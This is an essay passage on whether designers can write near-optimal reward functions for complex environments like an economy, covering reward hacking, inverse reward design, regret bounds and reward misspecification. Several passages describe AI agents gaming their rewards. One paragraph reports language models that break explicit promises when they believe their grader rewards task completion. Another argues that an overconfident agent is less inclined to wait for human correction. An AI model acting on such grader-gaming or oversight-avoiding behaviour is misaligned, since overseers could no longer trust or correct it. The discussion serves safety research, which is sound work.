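# Can people write near-optimal reward functions for complex environments, such as an economy, without a simulator?

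## Reward functions and the people who write them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent acts, observes the results and learns from a score. A designer writes a rule, called the reward function, that gives a number to each state the agent reaches or each action it takes, and training pushes the agent towards behaviour that maximises the total. Some proposals for aligning AI with human aims assume that, for at least one environment they know, people can write a reward function that trains an agent to behave nearly as well as possible by the designer's own standards. Does this assumption hold for an environment as complex as an economy, where nobody can test the reward function in simulation first?

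The designer of a floor-cleaning robot can build a simulator, a model of the room in which the robot can easily run many times, and try a reward a thousand times before using it on the real robot. *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (2026) describes a government agent that governs simulated households. It sets taxes on consumption, income and assets, and chooses the share of output it spends. Its reward is total production multiplied by an inverse of the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. A designer who wrote the same reward for a real country would have only one economy, could not reset it, and might have to wait years to see the effects.

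Specialists in reinforcement learning have had less practice at writing reward functions than one might expect. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) points out that most research reports results on established benchmarks that already come with a reward function, so many researchers in the field have never had to write one. The essay *We need a field of Reward Function Design* roughly estimates that a 300-page textbook has a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, with the rest on how to maximise it.

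### The terms, in a room with two units of dust

A state is a description of the environment at one moment, including everything that affects what can happen next. An action is what the agent does at one step. A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The horizon is the number of steps over which the designer counts rewards, and the total reward is the sum of those rewards. Many versions of the total shrink later rewards by a constant factor per step, which is called discounting. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) uses discounting and gives the example of a central bank that learns an interest-rate rule from simulated histories of an economy.

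Suppose a cleaning robot operates for four steps in a room with two units of dust. At each step it can vacuum, which moves one unit from the floor into its bin, or empty the whole bin onto the floor, or wait. The state consists of the dust on the floor, the dust in the bin and the number of steps left. The true reward is the function that scores outcomes as the designer actually values them. This designer dislikes dust on the floor, so the true reward is −1 for every unit there at the end of each step. But the robot has a sensor in its bin and none for the floor, so the designer instead writes a function that gives +1 for every unit the robot picks up. The function the designer actually writes is called the proxy reward.

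| What the robot does | Dust on the floor after each step | True total | Proxy total |
|---|---|---|---|
| vacuum, vacuum, wait, wait | 1, 0, 0, 0 | −1 | 2 |
| vacuum, vacuum, empty, vacuum | 1, 0, 2, 1 | −4 | 3 |
| wait, wait, vacuum, vacuum | 2, 2, 1, 0 | −5 | 2 |
| wait, wait, wait, wait | 2, 2, 2, 2 | −8 | 0 |

The best possible true total is −1. The robot can reach the best possible proxy total, 3, only by spilling dust and collecting it again, which brings the true total down to −4. Regret is the true reward lost by following a given policy instead of the best one, so here it is −1 − (−4) = 3. The dust-spilling vacuum cleaner is an old textbook case of reward hacking, which means scoring highly on the proxy in ways the designer did not want.

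An obvious repair is to subtract 2 points each time the robot empties the bin. Spilling then nets 1 point, and cleaning without spilling nets 2. But doing nothing until the last two steps also earns 2, and a robot that does this has a regret of 4, so the repaired reward can do worse than the original. Discounting each step to nine-tenths of the one before breaks the tie. Prompt cleaning then scores 1.9, every dirtier course of action scores less, and regret falls to zero.

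That last version is a near-optimal reward function, meaning a proxy for which an agent trained on it has low regret in the design environment (the environment for which the designer wrote and judged the reward). Such a proxy need not resemble the true reward, and this one has no term for dust on the floor. Writing it took two corrections, even in a world with only 81 possible sequences of actions.

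### The reward design problem

The general problem has a compact statement. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, posed it about animals, asking which inborn rewards evolution would favour:

$$R^{*} = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[F(h)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of available reward functions, $h$ is the whole history of an agent that learns from $R$ in an environment drawn from some distribution, and $F$ is fitness, a score for the entire history. The optimal reward function is the one that maximises the expected fitness of the agent that learns from it. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) adapts the formula for an engineer with a single environment and replaces fitness with the designer's own total reward. In both versions, the reward function matters only through the behaviour it produces.

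No reward function works better than the true reward for an agent that always finds the best policy. But real learners have limited time, memory or computing power, and a different reward function can lead them to behavior that scores much higher on the true reward.

Singh and colleagues simulated a creature on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking did not raise fitness directly, but a thirsty creature could not eat. The team tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. A reward only for being fed did very poorly. The best reward function took off 0.05 points when the creature was hungry and thirsty but only 0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty, and every one that beat the best purely food-based reward penalised thirst to some degree. Performance depended heavily on the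 size of this penalty and peaked when thirst took off an extra 0.04 points. Creatures penalised too heavily for thirst did not eat often enough.

In Sorg's example, an agent can eat worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, or carry a worm uneaten to a pond and exchange it for a fish worth 1.0. Learning to fish takes about 12,000 steps. With a horizon between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the agent has time to learn fishing but not to profit from it, and the best reward in Sorg's search made worms very attractive and fish costly, the reverse of the designer's ranking. At horizons of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward made fish attractive and worms costly. Agents that kept the designer's ranking switched to fishing only at horizons of about 40,000 steps. The switching point also moved when Sorg changed how often the agent acted at random. A good reward therefore depends on the learner and the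 horizon as well as the environment, so knowing the environment perfectly would not be enough to choose one.

Sorg notes that the best candidate reward does at least as well as the true reward if the true reward is among the candidates. But in both experiments the researchers found the best candidate by brute-force search, which worked because they had already written down the fitness function and could simulate another lifetime with very little compute.

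*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) attributes the difference between the proxy reward and the true reward to the designer's mistakes rather than the agent's limits. Its reward design problem otherwise has the same parts: a true reward, a model of the world, a set of possible proxies and a model of how the agent responds to each. Someone who wrote a reward for an economic agent would probably have to deal with both a limited learner and their own mistakes.

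### Four abilities

The claim that people can write a near-optimal reward bundles together four abilities:

1. knowing what one wants;
2. expressing it in measurable quantities;
3. foreseeing, or observing, what an optimiser does with the resulting rule;
4. recognising a bad result.

Sorg assumes that designers know what they want, but concedes that they often do not. The designer of a self-driving car will penalise crashes and reward arrival, then find that the car uses the hard shoulder because nothing in the reward discouraged it. In *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) imagine a robot waiter that earns one point per dish served. It might track dirt over the furniture, knock over the wine, carry on serving through a power cut, or split one dish into several. They say people forget to mention what should stay as it is, because it is usually already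 the way they want it. In economics, uncertainty about what to reward is explicit. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) trains the same simulated government to raise growth, to reduce inequality, or to do both, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the ranking of tax schedules depends on which measure of social welfare the researcher picks.

Some goals are easy to write as a reward function. For chess, Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, assigns 1 to a won position, −1 to a lost one, and 0 to everything else. Van Roy calls an accurate specification "difficult, and perhaps impossible" in more complex domains, partly because there may be infinitely many states. A finance minister might have a clear picture of a fair and prosperous country but have only production figures and a Gini index to put into the reward function.

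Even on small tasks, designers can't reliably predict how well a reward function will work. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) benchmarks methods that write a reward, train an agent on it, observe the result and revise the reward. In one run, a language model wrote eight rewards for a simulated robot that had to press a button. All eight passed the checks made before training, but the trained policies' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%. When other people respond to the agent, the designer also has to anticipate their responses. *The AI Economist* (2021) trained a tax-setting planner in a simulated economy, and the simulated taxpayers learned to game the taxes, which the researchers could observe because they could run the simulation.

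A designer can watch a behaviour and still not recognise that it is bad. In the *Bird's-Eye View* experiments, a simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, although at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than three kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Contact force does not show on video. Two of the researchers rated recordings for whether the robot had done its task. Their ratings correlated strongly with the benchmark score for robot-arm tasks (0.78) but weakly for care tasks (0.36) and humanoid robots (0.26). Two raters are very few, and some of the disagreement surely comes from flaws in the score, since a humanoid could earn a high walking score by hopping backwards. But those flaws make the problem harder, because a designer who distrusts the score has little but the video to go on.

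The claim requires all four abilities unless something else makes up for a missing one. A simulator can make up for poor foresight, provided that the designer recognises a bad result when it appears. People who cannot put their wishes into a formula may still be able to choose the better of two behaviours, and a reward model, a learned function that predicts such judgements, can then serve as the reward. In the extreme case of the hungry creature on its grid, nobody needed any talent for reward design, because the fitness function defined what was wanted, expressed it and exposed every bad result, while thousands of simulated lifetimes replaced foresight. In a real economy, people disagree about the fitness function and have no simulated lifetimes to draw on.

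### Two neighbouring questions

A reward can be near-optimal in the environment it was designed for and fail elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe Alice, an engineer who wants her robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. Her design environment has no lava, so a reward that ignores lava works well there. But when the robot is deployed somewhere with lava, it drives straight through it. Their remedy, inverse reward design, infers the true reward from the reward she wrote and the design environment. It relies on Alice having written a reward that works well in the design environment, which is the ability in question here. Shah and Krasheninnikov stress that the robot waiter's bad behavior doesn't require a new environment, because the simple reward encourages it in the dining room it was written for.

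A good reward function also doesn't determine what the trained agent will pursue. The essay *Reward Function Design* distinguishes rewards that reinforce the wrong behaviour from agents whose learned goals differ from their reward, and illustrates the latter with people who refuse an addictive drug that their brain's reward system would score highly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. They also measure a different outcome, in which a model acts on its beliefs about the process that grades it. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 language model from a training run without safety training and trained them further on invented documents about the grader. A late version broke an explicit promise 87% of the time when the documents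 described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Such a model behaves identically to one that shares its developers' aims wherever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so low regret in the design environment is no evidence of which one the developers have.

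## The assumption that designers write near-optimal rewards

Inverse reward design (IRD), the remedy for Alice's lava problem, formalizes the claim that people write good rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat a reward function as evidence about what its designer wants, which a robot should interpret in light of the environment the designer had in mind. Under their Assumption 1, a designer is more likely to write a proxy reward the more true reward it produces in that environment.

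### From the proxy back to the true reward

The team describes each path through the environment, $\xi$, by a list of features $\phi(\xi)$, such as the number of steps on grass and the number on dirt. A reward function gives each feature a weight, and the reward for a path is the weighted sum of its features. The true reward has weights $w^*$ and the proxy has weights $\tilde{w}$. The design environment is $\tilde{M}$.

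The model of the designer comes first:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta \; \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M})\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the designer's prediction of how the robot will behave with a given proxy, so the expectation is the average true reward of that behaviour. $\beta$ sets how well she chooses. When $\beta = 0$ she picks a proxy at random, and as $\beta$ grows she comes closer to always picking the best one.

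Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, reverses the model:

$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde{\phi}\right)}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\, P(w)$$

$P(w)$ is the robot's probability for the weights $w$ before it sees the proxy, and $\tilde{\phi}$ is the average features of the behaviour the proxy produces in the design environment. The numerator is large if that behaviour would be good according to $w$. The denominator sums the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written. Without it, weights that score all behaviour highly would look likely whatever proxy she wrote.

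The denominator also takes the most computation, because for each term the robot must work out how it would behave under a different proxy. The team tried two shortcuts. One sums over a random sample of proxies instead of all of them. The other sums over possible paths, which can be interpreted as inferring the reward as if an expert had demonstrated the proxy's behaviour $\beta$ times. The better the robot assumes the designer to be, the larger $\beta$ is.

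Alice's design environment has no lava, so the robot takes zero steps on lava under every proxy. The weight on lava then multiplies zero in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and her proxy gives no direct evidence about that weight. She would have seen the same behaviour whether her proxy penalised lava, rewarded it or left it out, so the robot can't conclude that she is indifferent to lava.

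A robot that maximised its average estimate of the reward might still cross the lava, because high and low estimates of the lava's value could cancel out. The team therefore made the robot risk-averse. It draws a set of candidate weights from its updated beliefs, works out each path's worst case under those weights, and chooses the path whose worst case is best. If the candidates value a step on lava at −10, 0 and +10, the average gives no penalty for a shortcut across it, but the worst case is −10, so the robot goes round.

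A robot that plans for the worst case among candidate reward functions needs a common reference point, because adding a constant to a reward function doesn't change how it ranks outcomes but can change which candidate looks worst. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk research, Hadfield-Menell recalled that the first attempt at risk-averse planning "totally failed" for this reason. The fix was to choose a reference outcome that every candidate scores the same. A very uncertain robot falls back on that outcome, so if the reference is its starting state, it stays where it is. In a small comparison of reference points, the average behaviour from the design environment worked best. Staying put is safe enough for a robot on a grid, but an agent that sets taxes has no equally neutral option, because leaving the rates alone is also a policy.

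### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD in Lavaland, a grid world with dirt, grass, targets and lava. The design map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The deployment map was 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The true reward favoured reaching the target quickly, staying off the grass and avoiding lava. The team compared the share of runs in which robots touched lava when they used IRD and when they took the proxy literally.

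In the two easier versions, the robot had features that identified the terrain. One version tested whether the robot would avoid a terrain that the designer had never considered. The other tested reward hacking, using two sensors whose readings always matched on the design map. On the deployment map, one sensor identified lava as a target and the other identified it as grass. A robot that treated the proxy reward as the true reward could head for these false targets, while a robot that used IRD preferred a target that both sensors identified as one. IRD reduced contact with lava in both versions.

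The harder versions had no lava detector. The robot received 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a different distribution for each terrain, and the proxy gave +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. When the team fitted this proxy directly to 1,000 sample readings from the three familiar terrains, the results resembled those of the easier versions. Every method did worse when the readings first went through a classifier that could label squares only as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as a target.

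The experiment shows that a robot can work out which parts of a reward to distrust, at least on a small grid, but it provides no evidence about designers because none took part. The researchers drew the proxy reward at random in the easier versions and set its three values themselves in the harder ones. Contact with lava also has little to do with whether a proxy balances dirt and grass correctly, so a robot could pass this test with a proxy that produced mediocre behaviour on the design map.

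The paper lists several limitations. A risk-averse robot that has never seen a pot of gold will avoid the gold as well as the lava. The inference requires solving planning problems explicitly, which is a bottleneck in more complex environments. The method also represents rewards as weighted sums of features, and one of its candidate rewards must be close to the true one. For example, if the robot saw terrain as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of the three would capture what Alice wants.

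The last limitation is that the model assumes the designer's errors are random and independent. The team left systematic errors and experiments with people for later. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) reports experiments with people on a version that learns from a sequence of proxies.

### How much one proxy proves

The method represents near-optimality with the parameter $\beta$, and a small example shows how much depends on its value. Suppose a designer can write proxy A or proxy B, and each produces exactly one behaviour. The agent assigns equal probability to two objectives the designer might have. Under objective 1, A's behaviour is worth 10 and B's is worth 8. Under objective 2, A's is worth 8 and B's is worth 10.

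She writes proxy A. With $\beta = 2$, a designer who has objective 1 would do this with probability

$$\frac{e^{2 \times 10}}{e^{2 \times 10} + e^{2 \times 8}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-4}} \approx 0.98$$

and a designer who has objective 2 would do it with probability 0.02. The agent is now about 98% sure of objective 1, from a single choice between two proxies.

But suppose the designer could not tell the two behaviours apart, perhaps because they differ only in effects that appear ten years later. She would then write A half the time whichever objective she had, so her choice would be no evidence of her objective, and the right figure would be 50%. The proxy, the environment and the two objectives are the same in both cases, so the 48-percentage-point difference comes entirely from the assumption that she is good at choosing.

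Each value of $\beta$ also implies a level of regret. In this example, the designer loses 2 points of true reward whenever she picks the worse proxy:

| $\beta$ | Designer picks the better proxy | Agent's confidence after seeing it | Designer's average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 73% | 0.54 |
| 1 | 88% | 88% | 0.24 |
| 2 | 98% | 98% | 0.04 |

An engineer who sets $\beta$ to 2 therefore assumes that the designer loses an average of 0.04 points out of a possible 2. The agent can't check this from one proxy, so if the assumption is wrong, the agent will misjudge its own uncertainty.

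The assumption also becomes more demanding as the number of possible proxies grows. If we add 1,000 proxies whose behaviour is worth 8 under either objective and keep $\beta$ at 2, a designer with objective 1 writes proxy A only about 5% of the time. She nearly always writes one of the mediocre proxies, from which the agent learns nothing about her objective. $\beta$ would have to rise to about 5.5 to bring her back to 98%. An economy offers a huge number of quantities to reward and ways to weight them, and most combinations are presumably mediocre or worse. A designer whose skill, as measured by $\beta$, stayed the same would do worse as the number of such options grew.

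Systematic mistakes do more damage than random ones. Suppose the designer has objective 1 but is wrong about which proxy produces which behaviour. She will write proxy B 98% of the time, and the agent will become 98% sure of objective 2. If she makes the same mistake in three environments and the agent treats the three proxies as independent, its confidence in the wrong objective rises above 99.999%. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* combines proxies that a designer writes for separate environments and relies on this kind of independence, but an economist with a mistaken theory of inflation would probably carry it into every proxy.

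Risk-averse planning offers little protection here, because the robot draws its worst cases from the same beliefs. If the robot is 98% sure of one objective and draws ten candidates, all ten will be copies of that objective about 83% of the time, leaving it no other objective to guard against. If it were only 50% sure of that objective, the chance would be about one in a thousand.

### The defence from iteration

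Hadfield-Menell justified this assumption to Filan by saying that designers don't have to get the reward right at the first attempt. For example, a company that makes household robots might build a giant warehouse with a wide range of home interiors. It would hire roboticists, give them a loose description of what it wants, and have them adjust the rewards and the planning method until the robot behaved well. IRD assumes that by the time the robot leaves the warehouse, someone has "iterated enough to get to behavior that is well adapted to the environment".

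Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher and a co-author of the robot-waiter paper, gives the same justification in a newsletter on Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*. Designers usually test a reward and see what behaviour it encourages, so the reward they settle on is informative about good behaviour in the environment where they tested it.

This is a good defence for the warehouse, because it explains how someone with poor foresight could end up with a near-optimal reward. But near-optimality then depends on feedback from the warehouse as well as on the designer. If a robot damages something in a way that nobody notices, the roboticists will stop adjusting the reward too early, and IRD will treat the damage as part of what they wanted.

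Hadfield-Menell also offered Filan a second reading, in which the design environment exists in the designer's head, as her idea of the situations the agent will probably meet and how it will respond to different incentives. On this reading, IRD describes how to follow instructions well, by considering the context the speaker had in mind before deciding what the words imply. That is sensible advice for an assistant, and it doesn't require an actual design environment such as a warehouse.

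If iteration is impossible, the defence rests on this second reading alone, which is much weaker. Someone who writes a reward for an agent that runs an economy has some mental model of how the economy works and how the agent will behave in it. IRD can allow for circumstances that this model leaves out, as it does with lava, but it has no comparable way to allow for errors about circumstances the designer did consider. In the formula, $\pi$ stands both for the behaviour the designer predicts and for the behaviour the robot works out when it interprets her proxy. If the two differ, the robot will mistake an unintended consequence for something she chose.

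One could respond by setting $\beta$ low. This would describe the designers more accurately, and the mathematics would still work. But an agent with a low $\beta$ learns little from the reward, so it keeps most of its original uncertainty and, if it is risk-averse, mostly follows its fallback. Someone also has to decide how low $\beta$ should be. The warehouse company could estimate it from the roboticists' track record, but a government that has never trained an agent on its economy has no such record.

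A single number may also be too simple to describe what designers know. A finance minister could judge quite reliably that more production is better, other things equal, but be close to guessing about how much growth would justify a one-point rise in the Gini index. The model uses one $\beta$ for both judgements. Hadfield-Menell suggested to Filan that studying some of these questions would require a richer account of how people design rewards and how they go wrong. The same interview contrasts the laboratory, where researchers can accept some broken hardware, with the outside world, where they often have to get the details right "in the first go".

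### Later versions and published doubts

Later work extended IRD mostly by giving the robot more evidence from the same kind of designer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) has the robot seek more information from the designer, but still assumes that she approximately solves the reward design problem and implicitly knows the true reward. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has her write one proxy reward per environment, and again uses $\beta$ to set how close to optimal she is assumed to be.

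*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) goes further by making iteration part of the method. An assistant program treats the designer's current reward as a proxy that is reliable only in the environments she has seen. It proposes new environments where that reward is likely to fail, she revises the reward, and the process repeats. The researchers tested this on simplified autonomous driving. They still assume that she writes approximately optimal rewards for the environments she has seen, which is plausible if she can watch a simulated car leave the road. For an economy, she would need a simulator to examine each proposed environment, so this method depends on simulation even more than the original does.

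Attempts to scale up the inference have run into a more practical problem. In a comment on *Immobile AI makes a move* (Armstrong, 2021), a post about a related idea, Shah recalled at least one project at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley in which researchers tried to scale up IRD and found it hard to get working. Hadfield-Menell told Filan the same year that the inference methods of the time could not track the right kind of uncertainty for truly advanced systems. Faster inference would address that difficulty, but it would not make designers better at writing rewards.

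Shah likes the paper's central insight, that researchers usually treat a reward function as conveying far more information than it does. Shah's doubt, raised in the newsletter, is about the wider programme IRD belongs to, in which machines learn what people want from what people do. This requires a model of how preferences lead to behaviour, which "sounds extremely hard to get completely right". Shah thinks the model may not have to be completely right, because an agent unsure of its reward may let people shut it down and correct mistakes as they appear. But Shah doesn't find it obvious that this would be enough.

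The two-proxy example suggests why it might not be. Suppose the agent can take an action worth 5 under objective 1 and −50 under objective 2. At 98% confidence in objective 1, the action has an expected value of about +4, so the agent has a reason to go ahead without waiting for a person who might wrongly stop it. At 50%, the expected value is −22.5, and the agent would do better to wait. An inflated $\beta$ therefore makes the agent less likely to wait for a person who might have caught the mistake.

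Hadfield-Menell's own dissertation gives a further reason for doubt. It identifies general conditions under which optimising any fixed, incomplete description of someone's preferences eventually leaves that person arbitrarily worse off. One remedy is to keep changing the incentives as problems appear, but this again relies on iteration, and the analysis assumes that the designer can stop the system and alter its incentives at will. A government can revise a tax agent's reward between budgets, but this is far slower and more expensive than iterating in the warehouse, and some of the damage may be permanent.

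A recent theoretical paper models the designer in nearly the opposite way. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, write

$$\hat{r} \perp \rho^* \mid r^*$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the proxy, $r^*$ the true reward and $\rho^*$ the actual environment. Once the true reward is known, the proxy carries no further information about the environment. Their designer conveys preferences in general, perhaps through a large set of choices between outcomes, and the agent then learns how the world works and finds the policy that scores best. In IRD the designer fits the proxy to a particular environment, and the whole inference depends on that fit.

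The difference matters because a fitted proxy, like the last one for the dust-collecting robot, can be much simpler than the preferences behind it. A designer who can't fit the proxy has to describe the preferences in enough detail to rule out bad behaviour she has never seen. Marklund and colleagues argue that this takes an impractical amount of information when the agent is sufficiently capable and the environment is complex. In such cases, they find that a fixed reward that scores only outcomes tends to lead to catastrophe, although the same reward can give valuable results if the designer limits the agent's capabilities by the right amount. They also accept that designers could typically fix the cases of reward hacking seen so far by modifying the reward.

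Someone who designs a reward for a real economy without a simulator falls between the two models. She knows far more about her environment than Marklund and colleagues assume, since she has statistics, history and economic theory. But unlike the roboticists in the warehouse, who learn from every trial, she has not seen what an agent trained on her reward would do. Past experience may be a decent substitute if the agent is weak and makes small adjustments to familiar policies. A more capable agent is more likely to find policies that no government has tried, and her knowledge of the economy helps least with those.

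## How accurate a reward function has to be

The roboticists in the warehouse can stop adjusting a reward once the robot behaves well. A designer who can't watch the robot has to judge the reward itself, and "near-optimal" could mean three things: the reward's values are close to those of the true reward, it ranks policies in the same order, or the agent that maximises it has low regret under the true reward. IRD needs low regret, but a reward can pass any one of these tests and fail another.

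### Close numbers, the same ranking or low regret

A reward function and its negative can be arbitrarily close together and still rank policies in opposite orders, as *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out. Suppose the designer of the dust-collecting robot means to give a reward of −0.001 for each unit of dust on the floor but types +0.001. With at most two units of dust, this proxy is never more than 0.004 away from the true reward, but it ranks policies backwards, and the robot leaves the dust where it is. Multiplying a reward by a million, on the other hand, changes the numbers enormously without changing the ranking.

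Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, also changes the numbers and keeps the ranking. The designer gives every state a potential, $\Phi(s)$, and adds the change in potential to the reward for each step:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $R$ is the original reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in $s'$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over a whole run, every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. If the potential is zero when the run ends, every policy's total changes by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the best policy is still best.

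In the dust room, without discounting, suppose the potential is −10 for each unit on the floor and zero once the run is over. The robot then gains 10 points for each unit it picks up and loses 10 for each unit it spills, and the last step adds 10 for each unit still on the floor when that step begins. The four courses of action in the original table had true totals of −1, −4, −5 and −8, and now score 19, 16, 15 and 12. Their ranking is still correct, even though a single step's reward can be wrong by 20 points. The robot no longer benefits from spilling dust, because it loses the points it gained by picking the dust up.

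The final dust-room reward, with discounting and a 2-point penalty for emptying the bin, has zero regret but doesn't rank policies correctly. A robot that vacuums one unit, spills it and then waits has a true total of −7, which is better than the −8 for doing nothing. This proxy reward gives them −0.8 and 0, so it ranks doing nothing higher. Even the true reward can lead to regret if the agent learns too slowly, as Sorg's worm-eating agent did.

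| Reward the agent maximises | Close in numbers | Same ranking | Low regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny dust penalty with the sign reversed | yes | no | no |
| Dust penalty plus shaping | no | yes | yes |
| Discounted pay for picking up dust | no | no | yes |
| The true reward, with a slow learner | yes | yes | no |

The designer wants low regret, but regret depends on behaviour she may never have seen, so Skalse and colleagues looked for a distance between reward functions that she could use instead. In a known environment, two rewards rank all policies identically if and only if one can be turned into the other by shaping, multiplying by a positive number, and moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing its average. Their measure removes these differences and compares what is left. They proved that a small distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case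 regret across all changes of policy that increase the proxy reward. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, one version of the measure had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for each of two earlier measures.

But to use the measure, a designer needs the true reward for comparison and many samples from the environment, and a finance minister has neither. Even in a simulated robot arm, sampling noise raised the estimated distance between a reward and its shaped version to 0.90, when it should have been 0. The estimates still put the rewards in the right order, since the estimated distance to the reward's exact negative was 1.71.

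### From error to regret

She can still reason about numerical closeness without running anything. Suppose the proxy $\hat{r}$ is within $e$ of the true reward $r$ in every state, and the agent acts for $H$ steps. Any policy's total then differs by at most $eH$ between the two rewards. Write $J$ for the total, $\pi^*$ for the policy that is best under the true reward and $\hat{\pi}$ for the policy that is best under the proxy:

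$$J_r(\pi^*) \;\le\; J_{\hat{r}}(\pi^*) + eH \;\le\; J_{\hat{r}}(\hat{\pi}) + eH \;\le\; J_r(\hat{\pi}) + 2eH$$

The first and last inequalities each swap one reward for the other, which changes a policy's score by at most $eH$. The middle one holds because no policy scores higher on the proxy than $\hat{\pi}$. Regret is therefore at most $2eH$. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives a discounted version of the argument, in which $1/(1-\gamma)$ replaces $H$.

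With an error of 0.01 per step and a horizon of 10,000 steps, the agent loses at most 200 points. If the best policy earns 1 point per step, that is 2% of its total of 10,000. But if the best policy earns 0.02 per step, its total is only 200, so the agent could lose everything. For example, suppose the agent chooses between a job that truly earns 0.02 per step and one that earns nothing, and the proxy scores both at 0.01. The agent has no reason to prefer the useful job, and if it takes the other one, it loses all 200 points.

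A longer horizon raises both the possible loss and the possible gain, so the designer should compare $2e$ with the average reward per step. She should measure that average relative to what a poor policy would earn, because adding a constant to every state's reward raises the average without changing how much more a good policy earns than a poor one. Recent theory suggests that she can't expect a much better guarantee. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026), which concerns learning rewards from data, gives a lower bound in which an error of this uniform kind contributes regret of the same order as the error itself.

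The bound also requires the error to be small in every state an optimiser can reach. Suppose the proxy is exactly right except in one state, which it scores at 2 points per step when the true value is zero. The agent will stay in that state if it can, and an agent that could have earned 1 point per step loses 10,000 points. If earlier policies rarely visited the state, the proxy's average error on past records would be almost zero. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues similarly warn that a learned reward can seem sound when researchers judge it by the policy they trained alongside it, but fail when they use it to train a new policy from scratch. An error like this could also go unnoticed in economic records, which don't cover policies that no government has tried.

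Small errors in the reward can also produce large changes in behaviour. Xu (2025) proves in *The Policy Cliff* that the best achievable total changes smoothly as the reward changes, while the best policy can jump when two actions are nearly tied. If the bound holds and $e$ is small, a jump does little harm, because the two policies must be almost equally good. It becomes harmful when the reward omits what makes one policy better than the other, as the dust-room reward did before discounting was added to favour prompt cleaning over late cleaning. Xu also shows that rewarding the agent for some randomness in its choices removes the jumps but makes its behaviour less decisive.

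Errors about how the environment works can do more damage than errors in the reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives a safe horizon, a number of steps within which no policy can beat another by more than a chosen margin in an imperfect model and lose to it by more than that margin in the real environment. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the margin is 1 point, and the model misplaces at most 1% of the probability of what happens next, the safe horizon is 11 steps. For an error of 0.01 in the reward, the argument behind the $2eH$ bound gives 100 steps. The possible damage from a faulty model grows roughly with the square of the horizon, while the damage from a faulty reward grows in proportion to it. A designer who uses economic theory to predict what her reward will do is exposed to both kinds of error.

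### Treating means as ends

A bound describes the worst case, and one might hope that ordinary mistakes do less harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, studied a very ordinary mistake, which is to give some reward to things that are useful only because of what they lead to. They built an environment with three states:

- The common state has a reward of 0. If the agent tries to move on, it succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step.
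- The instrumental goal has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on.
- The terminal goal has a large reward, $M$. The agent then returns to the common state.

The best policy always moves on. With $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99 points, or 0.97 per step. The worst policy moves to the instrumental goal and stays there, earning −1 per step forever.

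Suppose the designer knows that the instrumental goal leads to something good, and so writes +1 for it instead of −1. Under this proxy, a full cycle earns 101 points in 102 steps, or 0.99 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there and gets the lowest possible true reward. The designer's error of 2 points in one state is small compared with the 100 points for the terminal goal, but it is about twice what the best policy earns per step, so the $2eH$ bound does not rule out this outcome.

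The researchers describe the mistake more generally using the value of a state, $V_*$, which is the total reward an agent can expect after reaching it, measured against the long-run average. Here the instrumental goal has a reward of −1 but a value about 97 points higher than that of the common state. A proxy conflates reward and value if, apart from scaling and adding a constant, it has the form

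$$\hat{r} = (1-\kappa)\,r + \kappa V_*$$

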